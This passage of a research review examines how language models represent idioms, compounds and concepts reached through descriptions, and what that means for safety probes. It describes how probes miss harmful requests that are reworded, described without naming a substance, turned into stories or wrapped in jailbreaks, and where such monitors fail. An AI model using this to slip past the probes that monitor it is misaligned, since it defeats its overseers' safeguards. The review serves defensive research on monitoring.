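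The study may have missed a stored meaning because it averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a compound. In a model such as Llama-2, the hidden state at "grey" can't contain information about the later token "matter", so averaging dilutes any compound meaning computed at the last token. The study also used the last four layers, while the idiom experiments found retrieval in much earlier layers. Its results show that a simple average is a poor measure of idiomatic meaning, but they are weak evidence that the models lacked that meaning.

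Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' hidden states with their answers to questions. One test used compounds such as "trenchcoat", which is a coat, and "turncoat", which is not. Across twelve models from four families, accuracy ranged from 45 to 96 percent, and larger models were often worse. Gemma 2 scored 77 percent with 2 billion parameters but 45 percent with 9 billion. Similarities between the models' internal vectors nevertheless distinguished the two kinds of compound better than a random baseline.

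Dhar and colleagues found the same mismatch between hidden states and answers with adjectives. Setting a new record implies setting a record, but being an alleged thief does not imply being a thief. Linear classifiers could recover from hidden states whether such an inference holds, even in models that answered badly. Llama-2-7B's score on this task dropped from 78 to 18 out of 100 after it was trained to follow instructions. A drop that large probably reflects how the model responded to the prompt more than what information it had. The researchers did not alter the hidden states, so they could not tell whether the models used the information the classifiers found.

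### Whether the parts alone give the relation between them

To compose "tear gas", a model has to infer that the gas causes tears, which neither word means on its own. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, asked whether hidden states contain such relations. They used 300 compounds in groups of five. One group pairs "gas lamp" with "battery lamp", which has the same relation (the lamp uses gas or a battery), and with "cabin lamp", which has a different one. The group also includes two compounds that keep the first word, "gas car", which has the same relation as "gas lamp", and "gas hose", which does not.

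One study measured whether compounds with the same relation between their nouns had more similar hidden states, using the word after the compound so that the model had already processed both nouns. The correlations were positive but small, at most 0.21 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.18 in GPT-2. They were generally higher when the two nouns appeared together than when the researchers put each noun in its own sentence and averaged the results. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the relation that came from combining the nouns.

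A second test gave a different picture. For another 60 compounds, 34 people had judged which of 18 relations applied, giving each compound a list of 18 numbers. Kendrick and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these numbers from hidden states, leaving out two compounds at a time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the predictions for the two compounds, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the true lists, and *d* is the error between a prediction and a list, the probe succeeded when:

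*d*(*p*₁, *t*₁) + *d*(*p*₂, *t*₂) < *d*(*p*₁, *t*₂) + *d*(*p*₂, *t*₁)

The correct pairing had to fit better than the swapped one, which would happen half the time by chance. For GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model, the probe did clearly better when the nouns appeared together. For Phi-1 and Llama-3.2-3B, it did about as well when the nouns appeared separately.

Kendrick and colleagues suggest that Phi-1 and Llama-3.2 learned in training which relations usually go with each noun. For example, "gas" before the name of an appliance usually names its fuel. In the first test, the matched groups made such associations less useful because the same noun took part in different relations, and Llama-3.2 did benefit from seeing the nouns together. A probe that recovers the right relation may therefore be detecting associations of the individual words rather than a meaning the model composed from them.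 Both data sets were small, so the differences between models are only suggestive.

### How "up" changes in frequent phrases

Houghton and colleagues adapted the human experiment on hearing "up" to test whether frequent use alone leads a model to store a regular phrase. For each layer of a model, they trained a probe on 1,000 sentences that used "up" as a preposition but not directly after a verb. The probe had to distinguish "up" from 1,000 other words in the same sentences. In OLMo-3 7B, the probes were more than 99 percent accurate in every layer.

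They then applied the probes to 4,081 combinations of a verb and "up", such as "pick up", using at most 20 sentences for each. Most were not very predictable. For the median combination, "up" followed the verb in only about one of every 220 uses.

The probe's score is a log-odds, which means that a score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*). At the last layer of OLMo-3 7B, the average score was 8.25. It fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation of frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation of predictability. If *f* and *q* are a phrase's frequency and predictability in standard deviations above average, the fitted model is:

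*s* = 8.25 − 1.00*f* − 2.72*q* − 0.01*fq*

For a phrase two standard deviations above average in both, this gives 8.25 − 2.00 − 5.44 − 0.04 = 0.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 68 percent. The table compares this with less extreme cases.

| Frequency | Predictability | Score | Probability that the token is "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 8.25 | 99.97% |
| +2 | Average | 6.25 | 99.8% |
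| Average | +2 | 2.81 | 94% |
| +1 | +1 | 4.52 | 99% |
| +2 | +2 | 0.77 | 68% |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the effects stay linear among phrases that are rare in the sample. Individual phrases will fall on both sides of the estimate. The probe would still favour "up", since its confidence declines only gradually.

Houghton and colleagues found weaker effects in three small models that they trained on a collection of about 150 million tokens, somewhat less language than a college-age adult has encountered. Frequency and predictability both lowered the score in all three, but predictability lowered it by at most 0.23 per standard deviation, compared with 2.72 in OLMo-3 7B. In the larger models, the effect of predictability also appeared in earlier layers.

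### The control for meaning

The weaker meaning of "up" in phrases such as "give up" could also lower the score of a probe trained on the preposition. To check this, Houghton and colleagues trained a second set of probes to also detect "up" inside longer words, such as "cup" and "puppy", where it has no meaning of its own. The table gives the change in score per standard deviation for both sets of probes.

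| Model | Preposition probe: frequency | Preposition probe: predictability | Letter-string probe: frequency | Letter-string probe: predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |
| Small model, 125M parameters | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09 (unclear) |
| Small model, 350M | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Small model, 1.3B | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |

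Frequency had the same effect as before in all four models. Predictability had a large effect in OLMo-3 7B, but in the three small models its effect was unclear, negative or even slightly positive. The small models were all trained on the same text, so the amount of text doesn't explain the differences between them, and neither does a steady effect of size.

The control makes fading meaning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Half of the probe's positive examples were still prepositions, so the probe could have kept relying partly on the preposition's meaning.

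The researchers also tested Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose encoder processes sound and whose decoder writes text. In the decoder, the score fell with both frequency and predictability, even after they accounted for how long the speaker took to say "up", so slurred pronunciation is an unlikely cause. In the encoder, neither effect was clear with the preposition probe, and the score from the broader probe rose slightly with frequency. The pattern therefore seems to arise where a model processes text, and does not extend to every representation of a common phrase.

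### Splitting a word into item, class and interaction

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton and colleagues asked a similar question about single words, such as "walk" used as a verb. They averaged the hidden states of each word in each class (noun or verb) and split the average *M* into four parts:

*M*(word, class) = *μ* + *α*(word) + *β*(class) + *γ*(word, class)

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* is what a word's uses share, *β* is what the words in a class share, and the interaction *γ* is the remainder.

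Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one dimension is enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that "walk" has the value 3 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "run" has 3 and 5. The overall average is 5. "Walk" averages 6, so its item effect is +1, and verbs average 7, so their class effect is +2. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted value of 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is +1.

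The analysis covered 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, in six models. To reduce the effect of chance variation in the averages, it calculated the parts separately from two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common. At the deepest layer, the interaction made up 10 to 25 percent of the total for item, class and interaction. It was almost absent at the embedding stage and grew with depth. In individual occurrences of a word, it accounted for only 3 to 8 percent of the variation, while more than half came from the particular context.

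They then removed the shared class direction *β* from the hidden states and trained a probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. If nouns and verbs differed only along the shared direction, these probes should have done no better than chance (50 percent). The probes were right 94 percent of the time in Pythia-1.4B and 90 percent in the largest of the small models. For 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, the figures were 84 and 80 percent. Removing one shared direction therefore left plenty of information about the class, which matters for safety tools built on a single direction.

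### Storage or ordinary context

The 94 percent figure doesn't show that the model has a stored entry for "walk" as a verb, because a probe could identify the class from information about the surrounding words. Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", and the hidden states still contained that information after the researchers had removed the class direction.

Houghton and colleagues tested how much of the interaction the earlier context could explain. They trained a linear map to predict a word's hidden state from the state at the previous token, using words outside their test set. At the deepest layer, this map accounted for only 8 to 21 percent of the interaction, and a more flexible nonlinear map hardly changed the result. Most of the interaction therefore depends on the word as well as the context. This rules out simple carry-over from earlier words but not composition,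 because a model that composed the meaning of "walk" after "to", rather than retrieving it, would also need both.

An experiment with artificial languages also shows that an interaction can arise when there is nothing specific to a combination to store. The researchers trained small networks on languages in which a word and its class contributed separately. Networks with an ordinary nonlinear step still developed a detectable interaction in 45 percent of runs, compared with about 5 percent expected from false alarms. The interaction was tiny, with a median of about half a percent in the widest networks, so this effect alone probably can't explain the 10 to 25 percent found in language models.

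The results for "up" are somewhat better evidence of storage, because they depend on how often a phrase occurred in the model's training data. Houghton and colleagues argue that if a preceding verb were enough to change "up", the change should be about the same in every phrase. The decline also resembles the loss of token information that Feucht and colleagues found at the last token of names.

But grammar could produce a similar gradient. In "walked up the hill", "up" is a preposition, but in "picked up the phone" it belongs with the verb. If frequent and predictable phrases use "up" the second way more often, a probe trained on prepositions would score them lower even if the model stored no phrases. The letter-string probe reduces this problem, and the frequency effect still appeared in all four text models, so frequency is the more convincing result. A better test would compare common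 and rare phrases with the same grammar, then disable the early layers to see whether the common ones depend on them more, as idioms do.

So far, the evidence that models store opaque idioms is considerably stronger than evidence that they store regular phrases. If weapons vocabulary follows the same pattern, a model would retrieve the meaning of "mustard gas" in its early layers.

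## Concepts identified by a description instead of a name

When a prompt describes mustard gas without naming it, the model has no name to look up in its early layers. It might still form the same representation that the name "mustard gas" produces, or it might form a different one. The experiments on this question used everyday objects and facts about people and countries, so applying their results to weapons is an extrapolation.

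### From a definition to a word

In a reverse-dictionary task, a model reads a definition and supplies the word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave this task to 15 open models, using a database of 1,854 concrete objects. Each prompt listed example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The models improved with more examples, up to about 12 to 24. In a follow-up, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that Llama-3-70B named the right object 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24.

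Llama-2-13B also named the thing described in 74 percent of a separate set of 200 descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. An older model trained specifically for the task named 43 percent. The separate set is a useful check because a model could do well on dictionary definitions by memorising them.

It is less clear that the models composed the meaning of each description from its words, because putting the words in random order lowered performance by only 18 percent. For many objects, a model may associate words such as "blistered" and "soldiers" with the right thing without combining their meanings. Either way, the model reaches the concept without the name, as premise 2 of the argument about safety tools requires.

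The 2024 study examined what the models represented by taking the hidden state at the final arrow, just before the model produced the word. It then assigned each object to the category, such as animals or food, with the closest average vector. This was correct about 90 percent of the time. When the prompt gave a name before the arrow and the model only had to repeat it, accuracy was between 60 and 85 percent, depending on the model.

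A name and a description therefore produced different vectors for the same objects, but the tasks also differed. A model can use token-copying heads to repeat a word without using its meaning, but it can't name a described object that way. Finer properties, such as whether an animal lives under water, were also fairly easy to recover from the vectors for repeated names. So the difference may reflect what each task requires at the arrow rather than two representations of the concept.

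The follow-up found that the pattern of similarities among the described objects stabilized as the number of examples grew. The pattern from 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from 120, compared with 0.80 for one example. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### Where a model composes a description

The figurative meaning of an idiom emerges within the first few layers. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, 2026) looked for a similar point at which models combine the words of a definition. At a chosen layer, they merged the hidden states of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector and let the model continue. If the model had already combined the tokens into a stable unit by that layer, merging them should do little harm.

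The table shows the share of previously correct answers that four models lost when the researchers averaged the tokens of each word.

| Depth of the merge | GPT-2 Large | Qwen 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| 25% | 5% | 9% | 6% | 16% |
| 75% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 31% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |

In every model but Gemma, merging the tokens of each word did little harm when done at least a quarter of the way up the layers, which fits the evidence that models assemble words early. Merging whole phrases did substantial damage in the Llama and Gemma models. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition over many layers.

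When the researchers kept only the hidden state at each word's last token a quarter of the way through Llama 3 8B, the model lost 95 percent of its correct answers. This result is harder to reconcile with the detokenization experiments, because the last token should hold the whole word. Dropping the other tokens also shortens the sequence partway through the model, which never happens in training, so the disruption itself may have caused some of the loss. If the conclusion about phrases is right, a probe on an early layer could read a name before the model had finished working out a description.

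### Facts reached through an unnamed country

The question "What is the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship?" is multi-hop because answering it takes two steps, from Picasso to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Researchers call the unnamed country, Spain, the implicit subject or the bridge entity.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, compared this case with the direct question about Spain. They used GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Earlier work had found that when a question names its subject, the model uses MLPs in shallow layers to retrieve the fact at the position of the name.

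To follow the unnamed country, they converted the hidden state at the last position of the question into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer. If *p* is the probability of a token at a given layer, and *p*min and *p*max are its lowest and highest values across all layers, their measure was:

information = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min)

Information about the country peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the country, information about the country did not peak before the answer appeared. The measure shows the order of the peaks but not their strength, because every token reaches 1 at some layer, even if its probability is always tiny.

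An intervention provides better evidence that the model was using the country. The researchers altered the hidden state at the last position to make the country's tokens as unlikely as possible, with little effect on other tokens. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the right answer, while doing the same to an unrelated token had no clear effect. Suppressing the country in the MLP outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21. The researchers concluded that the model had retrieved the capital from deeper MLPs than it uses when the question names Spain.

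### Editing one depth or both

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. Suppose that an editor wants GPT-J to say that the capital of Spain is Hartford. The usual methods treat an MLP as a key-value memory, in which the word "Spain" produces a pattern of activity *k* and the output weights *W* turn it into content *v* about Spain:

*Wk* = *v*

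The editor changes *W* so that the same *k* now produces content that leads to "Hartford". After such an edit, the model answered "Hartford" to the direct question but still answered "Madrid" to the question about Picasso.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edited fact's position in the chain mattered. After an edit by PMET, a method that changes shallow layers, GPT-J answered 64 percent of questions correctly when it needed the edited fact first, as in "the mayor of the capital city of Spain". When it needed the edited fact second, as in "the capital city of the country where Barcelona is located", it answered 3 percent correctly. Before the edit, the scores were 51 and 42 percent, so the second kind of question had been only slightly harder.

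The paper's method, IFMET, makes two edits. It first changes shallow layers using a direct prompt, "The capital city of Spain is". It then changes deeper layers using a two-step prompt that leads to Spain without naming it. On the benchmark questions that needed the edited fact at the end of the chain, accuracy rose from 7 percent with PMET to 33 percent with IFMET, and the share of old answers fell from 42 to 24 percent. Over all 3,000 questions, which had two to four steps, accuracy rose from 11 to 23 percent, so most answers were still wrong.

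On a smaller set of questions, the researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Edit | Multi-hop questions correct | Direct questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow layers only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Shallow and deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deeper layers only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Both edits in shallow layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Both depths, direct prompts only | 17.7% | 100% |

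Depth mattered, because the two-step prompts didn't help when the second edit also went into shallow layers. But editing the deeper layers with direct prompts helped only slightly. An inferred "Spain" therefore seems to reach the deeper MLPs as a different pattern from a named one, and an edit fitted to the named pattern doesn't carry over well to the inferred one. This supports the idea that the two routes use partly different directions or weights, at least for facts about countries in one old model.

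### What later work confirmed and revised

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, examined the same process in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. They scored each neuron by how much its output *v* raised the log probability of the answer *w*, given the rest of the hidden state *h*:

importance = log *p*(*w* | *h* + *v*) − log *p*(*w* | *h*)

The highest-scoring neurons are called value neurons. Other neurons, called query neurons, contributed little to the answer directly but activated the value neurons in later layers. In GPT-J, disabling the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 lowered performance by 46 percent, and doing the same in layer 18 lowered it by 62 percent. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17.

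These results support a sequence in which an inferred subject triggers retrieval in later layers, but the particular layers don't generalise. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the query neurons were mostly in layers 27 to 29 and the value neurons in layers 30 to 32, and both shifted with the subject matter. The layer numbers for GPT-J need some caution, because *ACE* places its value neurons in layers 28 to 30, while GPT-J's layers run from 0 to 27.

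Editing the layers that contained both kinds of neuron raised average accuracy on multi-hop questions from 37 percent with PMET to 46 percent in GPT-J, and from 21 to 58 percent in Qwen3-8B. The test used only questions that the unedited models could answer, and the prompts encouraged written reasoning, so these scores aren't comparable with those for IFMET. When only one fact in a chain had changed, however, PMET did better on GPT-J, with 49 percent against the new method's 45.

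A more serious revision is that the final answer can be detected at an earlier layer than the steps leading to it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They inserted hidden states from each layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe them, and recorded the earliest layer whose hidden state made the model mention each person, place or thing in the chain. On two-step questions in Llama, the unnamed middle step first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first middle step at 5.6.

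The 2024 account therefore holds for two-step questions but not in general. Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related facts at once and deeper attention layers then select the answer. But descriptions generated from shallow layers are noisy and can mention the right country by chance. When the researchers filtered out likely false matches, the answer to four-step questions still appeared before the first intermediate step in Llama.

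### Two retrieval sites or two stores

Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. If GPT-J identifies Spain around layer 16, it can't then use layer 5 to retrieve the capital, so the fact must also be available higher up. Storing the capital twice would naturally explain the failed edits, but the fact could be available in both places without two complete copies.

The model may not have needed the fact about Spain. If "Picasso" often appears near "Madrid" in its training text, it may have learned to associate the two directly. Editing Spain's capital would leave that association in place, so the model could still give the old answer without storing a second copy of the fact. This is unlikely to be the full explanation for GPT-J, because suppressing "Spain" in the intervention on the unnamed country made the answer less probable. Shortcuts could still explain the results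 on some questions. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting GPT-J's early activity at the end of a question did more harm than corrupting it at the subject, which would be expected if the model sometimes goes directly to a likely answer. In Llama 3 8B, corrupting it at the subject did more harm.

A single fact may also be spread over many layers and retrieved in one long process. *Back Attention* (2025) reports that a model first uses layers 7 to 20 to retrieve general features of a named subject, then layers 20 to 31 to combine those features with the relation in the question, such as "capital of". In two-step questions that the model got wrong, the features of the middle subject, which the model had to infer, became available only around layer 28, so the model could use only the last few of the layers that hold the combined information.

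The editing results are also evidence against two fully separate stores. Editing only GPT-J's deeper layers, using prompts that never named the subject, still made the model give the new answer to 67 percent of direct questions. Direct questions pass through those layers too, so a change there can override what the shallow layers retrieved. A successful edit at some depth is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

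The best evidence for actual duplication comes from small models trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on single facts and on two-step conclusions drawn from them. The model learned to combine facts in new ways only after about 50 times as much training as it needed to fit the training examples. By then, its lower layers retrieved the first fact and its upper layers retrieved the second.

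Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-step conclusion. The model could recall these facts but never learned to combine them, even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues explain that nothing in training pushed the model to store a second copy of them in its upper layers. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the model could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact and could use facts that had appeared only on their own.

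Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for duplication by measuring how much models can hold. Earlier work had estimated that a fully trained transformer stores about two bits of information per parameter. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has 17 relations, such as a boss and a best friend, to other people in the group. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the minimum sizes, ignoring the names themselves, are roughly:

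| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once (17 × 1,000) | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-step answer separately (17 × 17 × 1,000) | 2,900,000 | 1,450,000 |

The models' measured capacity fitted the second row best when they had to answer two-step questions immediately, and the first row when they wrote out the middle step first.

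This is the most direct test of whether models store facts twice, but it depends on the estimate of two bits per parameter. The researchers measured only about 1.6 for single facts in their main setup. Probes also did not support the result, because the middle person was no easier to read from the hidden states of models that combined facts than from those of models that had memorised the answers. The models had at most 15 million parameters and were trained only on these invented profiles.

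A second copy of a fact in the right layers may not be enough for a model to combine it with another fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact but did no better than chance when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born. If facts were stored at random depths and their order were the only obstacle, the models should have combined about half the pairs. The researchers then trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed to combine them.

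Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the form of the middle step. Training on the first fact teaches the model to output "Hay", and training on the second teaches it to respond to "Hay" as input, so the vector for one purpose may not work for the other. The IFMET result, in which direct prompts did little even in the deeper layers, fits this explanation, but neither experiment compared the two vectors directly.

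However, Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also correctly answered about 20 percent of questions that combined one invented fact with one from its original training, such as who created an invented person's favorite programming language. Because the person was invented, Llama could not have relied on an earlier association between that person and the language's creator.

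*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found a similar unevenness using 45,595 two-step prompts about real facts. It reports substantial evidence that models work out the middle step, but the evidence that they complete both steps was strong for at most 23 percent of the types of fact tested.

The evidence for two retrieval sites is therefore much stronger than the evidence for two stores in models trained on ordinary text. A safety intervention that acts only where the model retrieves facts about a named substance could fail by missing the later site, whether that site holds a second copy of those facts or the last part of the first copy.

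### Writing out the middle step

A model that reasons in writing can put the unnamed step in the text instead of carrying it in its hidden states. Once it has written "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", it can read the word "Spain" as it would in a direct question. The models that couldn't combine invented facts directly usually succeeded when they wrote out the steps.

Written reasoning should therefore make an edit to the shallow layers sufficient, but it helped GPT-J much less than that. On questions that needed the edited fact last, reasoning raised accuracy after PMET's edit only from 7 to 12 percent, and the model still gave the old answer 43 percent of the time. GPT-J is a weak reasoner by current standards and may have written the wrong middle step or ignored the right one, so the result shows only that prompting a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will name the subject and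 use it.

If a user describes mustard gas without naming it, a filter that looks for dangerous names may still find the name in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If the model works out the substance internally, the name won't appear in that reasoning. A later version of Balesni and colleagues' paper cites a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally used both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcuts. At least some commercial models can therefore take the middle step without writing it down.

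## Probes and steering vectors when the wording changes

A probe trained on the name "mustard gas" will detect a description of the chemical, even if the two produce different hidden states, as long as the probe relies on what those states have in common and not mostly on what is specific to the name. Some uses of steering vectors also depend on this overlap.

### Reading, adding and removing a direction

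For a hidden state *h* and a direction *v*, a linear probe compares this score with its threshold:

score = *v* · *h*

Steering adds a multiple of *v*:

*h* becomes *h* + *αv*

Removing the direction subtracts the component of *h* along *v*:

*h* becomes *h* − [(*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*)] *v*

Three numbers are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that the first represents a dangerous concept, the second the wording of its name, and the third the wording of a description. The name produces the state (1, 2, 0), the description produces (1, 0, 2), and harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0). A developer who has collected only prompts with the name subtracts the harmless average from theirs and gets the direction (1, 2, 0). The probe then gives these scores:

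name: (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 5

description: (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (0 × 2) = 1

A threshold of 3 detects the concept in the named state but misses it in the described state, although both contain the same amount of it. Removing the direction also fails on the described state. It reduces the named state to (0, 0, 0) but subtracts only a fifth of *v* from the described state, leaving (0.8, −0.4, 2). The concept drops only from 1 to 0.8, so later layers can still use it.

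If half of the developer's examples had been descriptions, the direction would have been (1, 1, 1). Both states would then score 3, so a threshold of 2.5 would catch both, and removing the direction would reduce the concept from 1 to 0 in each.

Real hidden states have thousands of unlabeled numbers, but the example shows that separate routes alone don't make a tool narrow. A probe along (1, 0, 0) would catch names and descriptions equally well, even if the developer had trained it only on names. Whether a real probe is narrow depends on which part of the state it uses.

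### What probes for malicious prompts rely on

*False Sense of Security* tested the usual kind of safety probe on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In the first test, the probe was trained on four fifths of a mixture of one collection of malicious prompts and one collection of benign prompts, and it classified more than 98 percent of the remaining prompts correctly.

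The probes correctly classified 79 to 95 percent of benign prompts from collections not used in training. But they detected only 0 to 43 percent of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Probes on larger models did no better, and one on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none of the HarmBench requests.

A score of zero is much worse than guessing, so that probe must have relied on a misleading feature, plausibly sentence form. Its malicious training examples were questions, while its benign ones were mostly instructions such as "write" or "describe". HarmBench requests are mostly instructions too, so a probe that had learned to treat instructions as benign would label them benign.

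The controlled experiments support this explanation. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on the original test, nearly as high as the probes.

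Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all missed more than half of the AdvBench requests, so reading a different layer didn't solve the problem. Changing the type of classifier made little difference on the harmless versions either.

The models themselves did much better. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of them recognised 96 to 99.8 percent of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests as harmful. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when asked. The judgement may not have been present in the hidden states the probes read.

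The results show that a probe can score almost perfectly on its own test and still rely on the wrong features. But the new collections differed in topic, source and sentence form, so the results don't show how much a probe's score drops when a description replaces a name and nothing else changes.

### Dangerous words in harmless phrases

Relying on words also produces the opposite error. XSTest is a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The *False Sense of Security* probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these questions. (The researchers give only this range, without separate results for each model.)

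A compound can cause the same error when one of its words names something dangerous but the whole compound doesn't, as in "bath bomb", a ball of soap ingredients that fizzes in water. In the three-number example, its state might be (0, 2, 0), which has the wording of a dangerous name but none of the dangerous concept. The table compares three probes.

| State | Probe along (1, 2, 0) | Probe along (1, 1, 1) | Probe along (1, 0, 0) |
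|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous name (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Dangerous description (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless phrase with the same word (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The probe trained on names scores the harmless phrase well above the dangerous description, so any threshold low enough to catch the description would also flag the harmless phrase.

Storing "bath bomb" as a whole might not prevent the false alarm. People who read "hogwash" still detect "wash", and a language model that has retrieved the figurative meaning of an idiom still represents the literal one. A model could likewise represent the correct meaning of "bath bomb" and still keep some trace of explosives in its hidden state at "bomb", where a probe might detect it.

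Word order also matters. At "bomb" in "bath bomb", the model has already read "bath" and can use it. At "bomb" in "bomb disposal", it has not yet read "disposal", so the hidden state is the same as in a threat that began with the same words. If a probe checks every position and acts on the highest score, a low score at "disposal" can't cancel a high score at "bomb". A probe that reads only the last token avoids this problem, but it depends on the model having carried the relevant information to that token.

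### Better examples and more positions

Developers can reduce both errors by training on harmless prompts that share the wording of dangerous ones. In the example, subtracting the harmless phrase (0, 2, 0) from the dangerous name (1, 2, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), the best of the three probes, without requiring the developer to collect any descriptions. This works only if names and descriptions share a direction in the real model and the harmless prompt differs from the dangerous one only in being harmless.

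Wu and Wei (2026) built large collections of such matched pairs for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They report that in many public safety datasets, a classifier can tell harmful from harmless examples by the words alone, which agrees with the word-counting result above. For one of their own datasets, they had Claude rewrite harmful requests in everyday language and write a harmless twin for each. A question about making "counterfeit money" became one about which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin was about "stage money". When a word kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, they used it on the other side in later pairs.

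They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million training examples, error fell steadily as models grew. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer. For Qwen2.5 models with *N* billion parameters, the error was roughly:

error = 0.15 × *N*^−0.22

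Doubling the size of the model reduces the error by about 14 percent. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Larger models also needed fewer examples. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the largest needed about 240.

Wu and Wei also compared a probe that reads the last token at one layer with one that reads every token at every layer. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the larger probe overtook the last-token probe at about 9,100 training examples. But they drew the test pairs from the same sources as the training pairs, so the improvement with scale may not carry over to new kinds of wording, and it did not in *False Sense of Security*.

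Google DeepMind tested its probes on more varied changes in wording. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training examples included attacks, ordinary prompts, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known breach happened. To make a harder test, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each attack from one test set into a story, and checked that a model's answer to the story would still be harmful. They also disguised the attacks with published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.

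The table shows four of the detectors they compared. One probe averages its scores over all tokens. Another, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the highest value of a moving average of its scores. The probe Google selected also uses the highest-scoring stretch of text, but it learns which tokens to weight most. The last is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads the prompt and classifies it.

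| Detector | Attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed | False alarms, security questions | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 70% | 48% | 11% | 8% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11% | 3% | 14% | 17% | 75% |
| Google's selected probe | 9% | 2% | 42% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 9% | 21% | 14% | 20% |

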